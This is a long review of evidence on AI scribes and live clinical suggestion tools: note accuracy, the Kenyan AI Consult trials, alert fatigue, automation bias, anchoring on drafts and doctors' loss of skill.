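Doctors give much less feedback when they have to volunteer it. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined written feedback from a large American hospital system where 470 doctors had used Abridge in 50,123 visits. Only 55 of them left comments, 467 in all, or fewer than one per hundred visits. Among the comments related to safety, the most common subject was medication, at 18.5%. Doctors reported wrong drug names, wrong doses and incomplete instructions for tapering off a drug.

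These comments can reveal a problem but not how common it is. One doctor wrote 151 of them. The second-largest group concerned sleep medicine, apparently because a single sleep specialist complained a lot. Most doctors presumably fix an error without reporting it, so a hospital that treats a lack of comments as a sign of accuracy will overestimate how accurate the notes are.

### Are human notes any better?

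Fox and colleagues had no human-written notes for comparison, so their one-in-three figure doesn't show that scribes are worse than doctors. In the companion paper, they used AI to compare 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with the transcripts of the same consultations. Every note differed from its transcript in ways that mattered, with an average of 10.7 such differences per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Doctors must have left some things out deliberately, because a good note is shorter than the conversation.

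In the largest direct comparison, clinicians' notes scored higher than AI scribes' notes. Ashok Reddy and colleagues at the Veterans Health Administration recorded five simulated primary care visits and had 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians write notes from the recordings. According to the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), 30 raters who didn't know who had written which note preferred the human ones in every case. The gap was widest for a visit about back pain, for which the clinicians' notes averaged 43.8 out of 50 and the AI notes averaged 20.3 (HealthDay, 2026).

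The clinicians weren't working in a real clinic with patients waiting, and nobody edited the AI drafts. Taylor Anderson, who led the five-product audit, told Federal Practitioner that the research hadn't examined the edited note that goes into the patient's record. Hospitals most need a comparison that includes those edited notes.

AI scribes do better in smaller studies. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared only 18 pairs of AI and clinician notes, each pair from the same appointment. The AI notes scored 37.1 out of 40 and the clinicians' notes 34.6, mainly because the AI notes were more thorough and better organised. They were slightly less accurate, scoring 4.67 out of 5 against 4.83. A single quality score can hide this difference, since good organisation can offset a factual error.

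In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025) compared AI notes from the scribe company Suki with notes written by specialists for 97 visits. According to Fox and colleagues, raters judged that 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the human notes contained invented content. All the study's researchers had ties to Suki. The 20% figure seems high for specialists, so the raters may also have counted reasonable inferences as inventions.

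*Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a study of 710 emergency visits that compared Abridge's AI notes with those of human scribes rather than doctors. Abridge's notes were about as good as the scribes' for adults, but worse for children. This may be partly because a parent usually does much of the talking when the patient is a child.

### Accents, languages and interpreters

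Speech recognition makes more mistakes with some speakers than others, but Anderson and colleagues found that only about 20% of significant transcription errors reached the note, probably because the language model can often infer the intended word from context.

Few studies have measured the notes themselves. Two of the five recordings in the Veterans study had accented speakers, one had background noise and one had people speaking through masks. Federal Practitioner reports that noise and masks widened the gap between human and AI notes. But with so few recordings, the medical problem in each case could also explain the difference. *Ambient scribe in general practice* found no difference in quality by patients' age, background or education, but the summaries were worse when patients switched between languages.

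When a consultation is interpreted, the interpreter's mistakes can end up in the AI scribe's notes. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026) tested two scribes on five scripted visits in Spanish and English, in which the interpreter made 20 deliberate mistakes. One scribe carried 55% of them into its notes and the other 60%. Mistakes in interpreting the patient reached the notes far more often (80% and 100%) than mistakes in interpreting the doctor (30% and 20%).

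In one scene, the doctor asked about black stools or bright red blood, but the interpreter asked only about the blood, and the patient said no. Both notes recorded that the patient had denied having black stools, a possible sign of internal bleeding, although nobody had asked about them in Spanish.

Sometimes a scribe correctly recorded what the interpreter had left out or changed. One picked up a child's wheezing from the original Spanish. In another scene, the doctor said to take a painkiller every six hours and the interpreter said every four. Both notes recorded six hours, which Rabotin and colleagues counted as an error avoided. But this may be worse for the patient, who would go home with the wrong instruction while the record showed the right one. The test was small and used August 2025 versions of the scribes.

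Scribes in India face most of these difficulties at once. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (Jaiswal, Shailya and colleagues, 2026) describes busy public clinics where a visit lasts about two minutes, relatives speak for the patient, staff interrupt and people mix languages within a sentence. The researchers found no large public collection of real Indian consultations for testing scribes under these conditions. In two collections of simulated Western visits, doctors spoke about twice as many words as patients and almost nobody interrupted. In a simulated Indian collection, patients spoke slightly more than doctors, and 12% of turns contained an interruption.

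Companies are deploying AI scribes without a shared test of accuracy. Jaiswal and colleagues interviewed people at four organisations that build or deploy scribes in India, one of which said about 2,500 hospitals and clinics use its product. One organisation measured how well its software recognised important words, while another mostly tracked cost and speed. A third tried using an AI model as a checker and found that it missed doses and drug names. The study didn't measure error rates. A hospital choosing between these products has only the sellers' figures, which can't be compared.

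## Do live suggestions lead to better decisions?

A doctor can correct a bad note before signing it, but a live suggestion arrives while the doctor is still deciding, so it may prevent a mistake, cause one or distract the doctor. An assistant that displayed every possible suggestion would be a nuisance even if it were always right, so its makers have to decide when a suggestion is worth an interruption.

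### When to interrupt

Suppose the software estimates a probability *p* that the doctor is about to make a mistake. Let *B* be the benefit of a correct alert and *C* the cost of a needless one, such as lost time or a lost train of thought. On average, an alert brings a benefit of *pB* and a cost of (1 − *p*)*C*. The benefit is larger when:

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If *B* is 20 and *C* is 1, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%. The software should then show an alert even if about 19 in 20 such alerts will be wrong.

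The threshold depends on the moment. If a patient has just started to talk about her husband's death, the harm from an interruption might be 5 instead of 1, which raises the threshold to 20%. A reminder about a vaccination can wait until she has finished, but a warning about an allergy has to appear before the doctor prescribes. Somebody also has to choose these values, and if a vendor counts extra income as part of *B*, billing prompts will appear at lower probabilities.

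Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research worked out a more general version of this rule in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His program, LookOut, read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It opened the calendar if the probability was high enough, did nothing if it was low, and asked the user if it was in between. If the user was too busy to answer, LookOut withdrew the question. An ambient assistant can't easily use that middle option, because asking the doctor a question is already an interruption.

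### Why most alerts may be false

Suppose doctors make a serious mistake in 5% of visits, and the software flags 90% of those visits and 10% of the others. In 1,000 visits, it would flag 45 of the 50 with a serious mistake and 95 of the 950 without one. About two in three of its 140 alerts would be false.

By the formula, these alerts are still worthwhile because each has a 32% chance of being correct, above the 5% threshold. But that threshold assumes doctors act on every correct alert. People who have dismissed many needless alerts start to dismiss the rest unread, a problem called **alert fatigue**. If doctors come to act on only one correct alert in ten, the average benefit of a correct alert falls from 20 to 2 and the threshold rises to 33%, so the same alerts do slightly more harm than good.

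Zhu and Callison-Burch (2025), in *Overhearing LLM Agents*, survey AI systems that listen to conversations and offer help without joining in. They point out that developers design many AI agents to assume that people will call on them only when they need help. An agent that overhears a conversation may hear a lot of speech that calls for no suggestion. One remedy is to wait until the user asks, which led to one-fifth as many activations in research they cite. But doctors have to suspect a problem before they ask about it, so this approach misses the mistakes they make confidently.

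### A safety net in Nairobi

The most extensive evidence on unrequested suggestions comes from Penda Health, a network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Its tool, AI Consult, reads clinicians' typed notes and doesn't listen to the conversation. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training plus a supervised internship and treat a wide range of patients without a doctor present.

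Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how Penda arrived at the design. In the first version, clinicians had to click a button to get feedback, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. The second version, introduced in January 2025, runs each time the clinician finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis. It sends the notes so far to OpenAI's model GPT-4o and shows one of three signals:

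- a green tick if there are no concerns
- a yellow bell for a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore
- a red pop-up for a serious concern, which the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing

Penda first tried running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or the laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the plan, and taking it back was awkward. Early versions also showed red alerts for gaps in the patient's history. These alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have changed the way clinicians worked too much, so Penda relaxed the alert threshold.

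Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) shows the tool at its best. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, saw a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose and thought he had a cold. The tool displayed a yellow alert to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened, heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a congenital heart defect.

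From January to April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits, and 108 physicians who knew nothing about the tool rated the records from 5,666 of them. In the main period, from March onwards, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). This is about one fewer diagnostic error per 18 visits and one fewer treatment error per 14.

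Installing the software alone did not clearly reduce treatment errors. In the first month, they fell by only 4%, with an uncertainty interval that included no change. The software also ran silently for the clinicians without access, so Korom and colleagues could compare how often visits ended with a red alert unresolved. At first the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so seeing the alerts made little difference. Penda then made the tool more reliable, coached its clinicians and showed them how they ranked against their colleagues. The rate fell to 20% for clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% for the others.

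The extra checking made visits longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it. Patients weren't clearly better off. About a week later, 3.8% of patients in the AI group were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients didn't respond to the follow-up call. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

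### A trial that followed the patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at Penda whose main outcome was patients' recovery. The trial assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. A treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group.

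Adjusting for clinic and clinician reverses the direction of the difference. The odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult (odds ratio 0.77). The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 45% reduction in the odds to an 8% increase.

The raw and adjusted figures can differ because the two groups came from different mixes of clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the AI group and 9% of the control group. If patients at some clinics do worse whoever treats them, the raw percentages partly reflect which clinics the patients attended. The estimate favoured AI Consult within 14 of the 16 clinics, although the individual estimates were imprecise.

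The trial was large enough to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, but it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Some of the control group had probably used AI Consult before, because the earlier study ended only four days before the trial began. If they had learned from it, the trial would understate the tool's effect.

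The notes improved much more clearly than the outcomes. Six Kenyan family physicians rated the records of 2,000 visits. With AI Consult, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note. But the tool made no clear difference to whether feverish patients received antibiotics or whether clinicians diagnosed high blood pressure. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents the model cost to run.

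### How notes can improve when outcomes don't

This is partly because most patients in primary care recover anyway. About 98% of the control group avoided treatment failure, so even much better decisions could have helped only a few people within two weeks. Some benefits, such as those from treating high blood pressure, also take years to appear.

The raters also saw only the record, which the AI had helped to shape. Clinicians could copy parts of its advice into their notes. Suppose an alert flags missing advice in the plan on when the patient should come back. The clinician adds a sentence, the alert goes away and the note gets a higher rating. The patient benefits only if the clinician also gives the advice aloud.

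Korom and colleagues saw a possible sign of this problem. When GPT-4.1 rated the records instead of physicians, the measured reduction in treatment errors was 22% rather than 13%. They suggest this may be an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it, because AI Consult had already steered the notes towards what a similar model rates highly.

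Outcomes can also mislead. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medicines later sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of patients who had received only appropriate ones. If a tool stopped clinicians from giving needless antibiotics, some dissatisfied patients might go to another clinic, and the tool would look worse in a study that counted those visits as failures.

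In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) directly examined the gap between notes and care at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Health workers with less training than doctors saw 660 patients and typed a plan for each, which they could revise after receiving feedback from a language model. A physician saw each patient separately, provided the actual treatment and later rated both versions of the health worker's plan without knowing which was which.

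Health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients in response to the feedback, and said it helped them provide better care in 95% of cases. But the physicians saw little improvement. They found at least one error in 64% of the original plans, and the revisions lowered that share by less than one percentage point, which could be chance. The revised plans omitted needed medicines slightly less often but included more useless tests.

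Academic doctors who had only the written records were more impressed. They reviewed 59 cases, chosen mostly because the physicians had rated the original plan as harmful or had seen a large change after the feedback. The table shows how much less common each problem was in the revised plans.

| Problem in the plan | Academic doctors, from the records | Physicians who had seen the patients |
|---|---|---|
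| Any error | 15.8 points | 3.6 points |
| Risk of short-term harm | 12.5 points | 5.0 points |
| Risk of long-term harm | 8.4 points | 6.5 points |

Only the academic doctors' results were statistically significant, but with 59 patients the physicians' estimates are very uncertain. Much of the disagreement between the two groups concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academic doctors may have understood the long-term risks better, or the physicians, having met the patients, may have doubted that more aggressive treatment would work for them.

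Laboratory tests provided a check that didn't depend on anyone's opinion of the notes. The feedback led health workers to order fewer malaria tests that came back negative, but more negative tests for urinary infections and anaemia. It didn't help them find more patients with these conditions.

The health workers also did not reliably pick out the good advice. They followed about a third of the recommendations, and did only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's. A hospital that relies on its staff to filter an assistant's suggestions would need to check that they can tell good suggestions from bad ones.

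### A thousand red alerts

In the Kenyan trial, Agweyu and colleagues had the expert panel review 1,000 of AI Consult's red alerts. The panel judged 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed 19.5% of the alerts, partly followed 57.3% and did not follow 23.2%. The panel considered the clinicians' decision about whether to follow the advice justified in only 28.4% of cases.

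The clinicians may not be at fault, because a panel reading records may not know that the patient had refused an injection or that the pharmacy had run out of the drug. One clinician complained to Korom and colleagues about getting red alerts for injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. Even appropriate advice may not help if the clinician was already about to do the same thing. Njeri told Michigan Public that she found the recommendations helpful about half the time, though they were seldom wrong.

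Reviewing the alerts can't reveal the mistakes that the software missed. In the 2025 study, physicians found treatment errors in 34% of the visits where AI Consult's final signal for treatment was green. The physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error, so the figure is uncertain, but a green signal didn't guarantee that the treatment was right.

The 92% figure may also depend heavily on the setting. The physicians in the 2025 study found treatment errors in roughly half of all visits. If 500 of 1,000 visits involved mistakes, the software from the earlier example would produce 450 correct alerts and 50 false ones, so 90% would be correct. In a clinic where doctors make mistakes in 5% of visits, about two-thirds of the same software's alerts would be false.

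### What changes when the assistant listens

Like live suggestions, AI Consult's feedback comes during the visit without the clinician asking for it, but it is based only on what the clinician has typed. An assistant that listens could pick up a symptom the patient mentioned and the clinician ignored. It could also raise it before the clinician had settled on a diagnosis.

Abaluck and colleagues found that giving the model the symptoms the physician had recorded improved its feedback, but only enough to close a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'. So missing information was only part of the problem.

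Listening also creates problems that AI Consult doesn't have. It is harder to tell from a conversation than from a typed record when the clinician has finished with the diagnosis, because conversation moves back and forth. *A Proactive EMR Assistant for Doctor-Patient Dialogue* (2026) describes a prototype that suggests next steps from live speech, and notes that a live transcript may lack punctuation. Without punctuation, it is harder to tell which symptoms a "no" applies to, and so whether to prompt the doctor about them.

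An earlier trial shows that software can detect a problem correctly without changing what people do. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2021) reports on software that monitored 5,242 emergency calls. The software recognised more cardiac arrests than dispatchers did alone, but alerting the dispatchers did not significantly improve their recognition. Cardiac arrest is a single, urgent condition with a clear response, so this task was simpler than most of what an AI assistant would have to do in a medical consultation.

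Companies have published more about the quality of their assistants' answers than about whether their suggestions change decisions. Abridge's *How We Evaluate Clinical Decision Support for Enterprise Readiness* (2026) describes tests of the feature that answers doctors' questions. Abridge scored the answers against more than 1,000 marking schemes that physicians wrote based on real visits, and tried to get the system to give harmful advice. In a separate check for dangerous errors, such as a wrong drug or a missed critical diagnosis, the system scored 99.5% on more than 1,000 cases. Abridge attributes most of the remaining problems to its source material.

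That is a good result, though at the same rate a million answers would include about 5,000 with a possible safety problem. The larger limitation is that in the feature Abridge tested, the doctor writes a question or picks one from a list, so the software doesn't have to judge whether to interrupt. The tests date from March 2026, before Abridge announced that its product would suggest topics during the visit. To evaluate unprompted suggestions, a hospital would also need to know how many appear per visit, how many are needless and what doctors do differently after seeing them.

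The closest published test of live suggestions drawn from speech is a simulation. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports 260 spoken consultations between 13 Spanish family doctors and AI-generated patients. In some, chosen at random, an assistant from the company Medsys listened and displayed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to consider. After each consultation, the doctor submitted up to three diagnoses.

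The list included the right diagnosis in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, a difference of 12.3 percentage points (2.7 to 22.6). The doctor's first choice was also right more often, 57.0% against 47.8%, but that difference could be due to chance. Consultations with the assistant took about 35 seconds (11%) longer. The assistant's own leading suggestion was wrong in 98 of the 260 consultations, and doctors showed signs of relying on it too much in those cases.

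The comparison favoured the assistant, because doctors without it weren't allowed to look anything up, which they could do in a real clinic. The researchers also deliberately chose difficult cases. One of the three researchers is affiliated with Medsys.

The effect seemed to depend heavily on how difficult the case was. The assistant raised accuracy by 44 points in the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by 8 in the easiest quarter. Both figures are probably exaggerated, because Cusacovich and colleagues measured difficulty by how often doctors without the assistant got a case wrong, with only about three such attempts per case. A case could look hard because a few doctors happened to miss it, and others would then do better on it even if the assistant had no effect. Similarly, a case could look easy because a few doctors happened to get it right, which could make the assistant look harmful.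 Ordinary clinics see far more easy cases than this test included, so even a small loss of accuracy in them could outweigh a large gain in the hard ones.

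## What does the assistant do to the practitioner's judgment?

In the Spanish simulation, doctors seemed to do slightly worse on easy cases when the assistant was listening. If that effect is real, wrong advice from the assistant led some doctors away from a diagnosis they would have reached alone. Doctors may also stick too closely to a draft note, lose skill or memory they built by working unaided, or talk differently because software is listening.

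### Accepting wrong advice

**Automation bias** is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgment or other evidence should have overruled it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions or ordinary reference sources if they wished. Half got error-free suggestions. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into the suggestions for three cases. About 70% of doctors in both groups chose to consult the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

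Doctors who received flawed suggestions in three of the six cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning across all six, compared with 84.9% for the other doctors, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (8.3 to 19.7). Their leading diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with correct suggestions, the gap in correct leading diagnoses on the other three was about 29 percentage points.

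The trial had no group working without AI, so part of the gap may come from doctors missing good advice rather than believing bad advice. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that the trial also had no group of doctors who hadn't taken the course. The trial therefore shows that the course didn't make doctors immune to bad advice, but not whether it helped.

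Cusacovich and colleagues did have a comparison without AI, because their assistant also produced suggestions in consultations where doctors couldn't see them. When its suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of consultations, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't. Doctors evidently make some of the same mistakes as the software without seeing its suggestions, so only the 17-point difference could be automation bias, and even that could be due to chance.

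Bad advice from a person may do as much harm as bad advice from an AI. Sánchez cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which the same incorrect advice reduced doctors' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or from a human expert. But a faulty assistant can give the same bad advice in thousands of consulting rooms, far beyond the few colleagues a human expert advises.

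An assistant can also mislead by showing nothing. Taib and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten British specialists as they read mammograms with and without AI prompts. Among the cancers that the AI missed, the specialists typically caught 71% when working alone and 39% with the AI. The test was small and deliberately included many such errors. Still, a doctor used to live suggestions might take an empty screen as a sign that nothing is wrong.

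### When a source seems to support the wrong answer

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested whether showing doctors the sources behind an AI's suggestion helps them judge it. The 46 doctors, who worked in dermatology in 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources. They judged whether each source supported that answer and could then change their own.

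The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. How they responded to the AI depended heavily on what they thought of its sources.

| What happened | Doctor thought a source supported the AI | Doctor thought no source did |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, AI right: doctor switched to the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
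| Doctor right, AI wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Trusting answers with a supporting source was sensible on the whole. The doctors gained 93 right answers by doing so and lost 15. The AI was right on 92.9% of the questions where most of the doctors saw support for its answer, and on 65.8% of the others. But it left the doctors with little protection when a source seemed to support a wrong answer.

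The bottom row of the table covers only 48 decisions, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive sources at random. A doctor who already found an answer convincing may have judged its sources more favourably, so the sources may have had less influence than the table suggests. On the other hand, these doctors had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's. In a consultation, a suggestion may appear before the doctor has formed a view.

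Doctors also reject good advice. In the same study, they kept a wrong answer about a third of the time when the AI was right. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors worked through complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests that doctors can't easily tell which advice to accept because checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one.

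Better models have since replaced the ones in these experiments, and Qazi and colleagues planted errors in half of the suggestions shown to one group. The results show how doctors respond to wrong advice, but not how often today's assistants would give it.

### Anchoring on a draft

**Anchoring** means staying too close to the first version or figure a person sees. A draft note gives the doctor a finished account of the visit before they have put their own into words. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient's chest pain is probably muscular, and the draft records "musculoskeletal chest pain". The doctor may sign it because it is nearly right, and the next doctor will read it as a settled diagnosis.

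Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, looked for this loss of doubt at University of California Health. They compared 62,811 sections of AI drafts with the same sections of the signed notes and counted hedging words such as "likely" or "maybe". In the sentences that doctors reworded, hedges appeared in 4,803 sections that had none before and disappeared from 3,135. The most common swap was from "likely" to "possibly". This suggests that doctors found the drafts too certain.

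The evidence for a shift towards doubt is weaker than it looks, because doctors also made the text longer. In the sections with a hedge before or after editing, the reworded passages grew by 55%, from an average of 12.75 words to 19.80. The number of hedges grew by 49%, from 6,990 to 10,381, so there were slightly fewer hedges per word than before. Doctors may simply have added detail, some of which contained hedges. The word list also had 386 terms for uncertainty and only 46 for certainty, so almost any added text would tend to count as a shift towards doubt. Added length doesn't explain the swap from "likely" to "possibly", but doctors made that swap only 71 times.

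In 89.5% of sections, doctors left the hedging unchanged in the sentences they reworded. They may have agreed with the draft or been anchored by it. Zhou and colleagues couldn't tell which, because they had no notes that the same doctors had written from scratch. A hospital could find out more by asking a random half of its doctors to write a one-line assessment before opening the draft. If those doctors then changed the draft's assessment more often, the others were probably anchoring on it.

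A randomised trial with real patients provides some evidence against anchoring. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, some doctors received an AI report before the visit. Software trained to tell their notes from those of doctors without a report did little better than chance. The researchers also found no significant differences between the two groups in history-taking, examinations, diagnoses, tests or treatment.

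This makes it unlikely that many doctors copied the AI's assessments wholesale. It is a weaker test of subtler influence, because the two groups' notes can look alike even if a report draws one doctor towards a wrong diagnosis and another towards a right one. Doctors can also keep their own view separate more easily from a report they receive before the visit than from a draft written in their name.

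### Writing as part of thinking

A draft may also affect judgment by sparing the doctor the work of writing. Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, interviewed 17 family doctors in the Toronto area who had used AI scribes. One said that typing had worked as a check. With a feverish patient, the doctor would sometimes look at the half-written note, wonder, "Why does my note look so short?" and then ask the questions they had forgotten. With a scribe, the doctor may not notice the gap until the patient has gone home.

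Defenders of the assistants reply that typing takes attention away from the patient. Another doctor in the study said that looking at patients instead of the screen revealed body language and facial expressions, which matter especially in mental health. A doctor who looks up may also see that a patient is breathing fast or protecting a sore part of the body. Twelve of the 17 described a lighter mental load, and 11 said the conversation could move more freely between topics.

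Both accounts are plausible, because typing helps with questions the doctor already has a routine for, while watching the patient can reveal a problem the routine doesn't cover. To find out which matters more, researchers would have to count missed questions and missed signs in the same visits, but Huang and colleagues had only the doctors' impressions.

### Losing skill

The best-known evidence that AI can weaken a medical skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. Margaret Zhou's *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks suspicious growths on the video, and whether a doctor used it depended on the date of the examination. The study included only examinations done without AI, in the three months before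 and the three months after the software was introduced.

Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the 795 earlier examinations and 22.4% of the 648 later ones. That is a drop of 6.0 percentage points (1.6 to 10.5).

The patients in the two periods differed. The share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which should have worked against the finding because men were more likely to have adenomas. Zhou raises two more serious concerns. It is unclear whether chance alone decided which later patients had an examination without AI, and the study doesn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Doctors who hurry find less, even if they have lost no skill. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, but these are rare enough that the study could have missed a moderate drop.

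A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 doctors who performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. The seven less experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of examinations before using AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, their rate afterwards was no better or worse than before they used AI. The six experienced doctors stayed at about 27% to 28% throughout.

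Pedersen and colleagues think the timing may explain the disagreement. The Polish doctors were still using AI on some days and working without it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. So the Polish result may reflect a temporary lapse of attention rather than a lasting loss of skill. The experienced Norwegian doctors may also never have relied on the software, since it hadn't improved their results, and so had little to lose when they stopped using it. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that more research was needed and that there was "no established solution against deskilling".

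These results carry over to consultations only in part. In a colonoscopy, the doctor searches a video for something visible, and the software marks the spot. Zhou cites research in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when such software was on, which suggests they searched less actively. In a consultation, the doctor must also decide what to look for. A scribe that only drafts notes leaves that decision to the doctor, who loses practice mainly in summarising. Live suggestions are more like the colonoscopy software. If the screen always lists the questions still to ask, doctors may stop running through their own list.

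Sánchez's search, which ran to August 2026, found no direct evidence on loss of skill outside colonoscopy. The Polish figures are therefore a good reason to test whether doctors who use live suggestions lose skill, but they can't show how much those doctors would lose.

### Losing memory

Five of the 17 Toronto doctors said they remembered patients less well when a scribe wrote the note. One had been able to recall a whole visit within 15 seconds by rereading their own note from the month before, but couldn't do this with the scribe's notes. The doctor wondered whether this was because of the layout or because writing the note had fixed the visit in memory.

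Shorter notes might solve the problem if it lies in the layout, but a better draft won't if doctors remember visits by writing the notes themselves. Clinicians in the English pilot had the same complaint about AI summaries, but neither study tested anyone's memory. A simple test would be to ask doctors about visits from a month earlier, half with a scribe and half without, before they open the notes.

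### Talking for the microphone

Like some of the English GPs, doctors in Toronto said aloud what they were doing so that the scribe would record it. Ten of the 17 thought this helped patients understand. Some also summed up the visit at the end for the scribe. One said the scribe had encouraged them to explain the reasons for their recommendations.

Other habits improved only the note. When a patient pointed and said it hurt "here", one doctor replied, "Oh, right there on your medial left knee." Another felt awkward listing all the signs a patient didn't have, which matter to the next doctor but mean little to the patient.

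Doctors also held things back. One told a patient she had a lump that needed further investigation, but waited until she had left to record that it was large, fixed to the chest and concerning. Doctors made private notes like this long before AI, but with a scribe, the doctor has to add any unspoken worry to the record separately, and a busy doctor may forget. In another case, the scribe's note left out a patient's metastatic cancer because she and her doctor both knew about it and hadn't mentioned it.

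No patients were interviewed, so the benefit to patients' understanding is the doctors' own guess. Huang and colleagues watched only five of the 17 doctors at work, and 12 of the 17 had been using a scribe for less than six months. The study came out in November 2026, but the fieldwork was done between September and November 2024, and newer scribes may make fewer mistakes.

### Does the practitioner stay in control?

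A doctor can edit any of the assistant's drafts and ignore any of its suggestions, and vendors often answer worries about AI by saying that the practitioner therefore stays in control. That freedom protects the patient only if the doctor notices the error, has time to deal with it, has grounds to disagree and faces no penalty for disagreeing.

All 17 Toronto doctors described the burden of correcting the scribe's mistakes. But one who found an unfamiliar detail in a note couldn't tell whether the scribe had made it up or the doctor hadn't heard the patient say it, and put the odds at "50/50". Doctors need to remember a visit well to check the note, and some of the 17 believed the scribe had weakened their memory of visits.

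Some errors show up only across many patients, so a single doctor can't detect them. Sánchez describes software for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone had tested it independently. When researchers tested it, they found that it missed two-thirds of cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors had seen the alerts one patient at a time, so they couldn't work out the overall error rate. For the same reason, a doctor can't tell from one visit whether an assistant favours diagnoses that pay well.

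Practitioners also have little time to check the assistant's work. A Toronto doctor described having to remember what the scribe had left out and what to delete, and not knowing whether to make the corrections between patients or at the end of the day. In the study of five American health systems, scribes saved 16 minutes of documentation a day. For a doctor with 20 patients, that is 48 seconds each, so an extra minute of checking per note would use up the saving. Doctors have even less time to check a suggestion made during the consultation, because the patient is waiting for them to speak.

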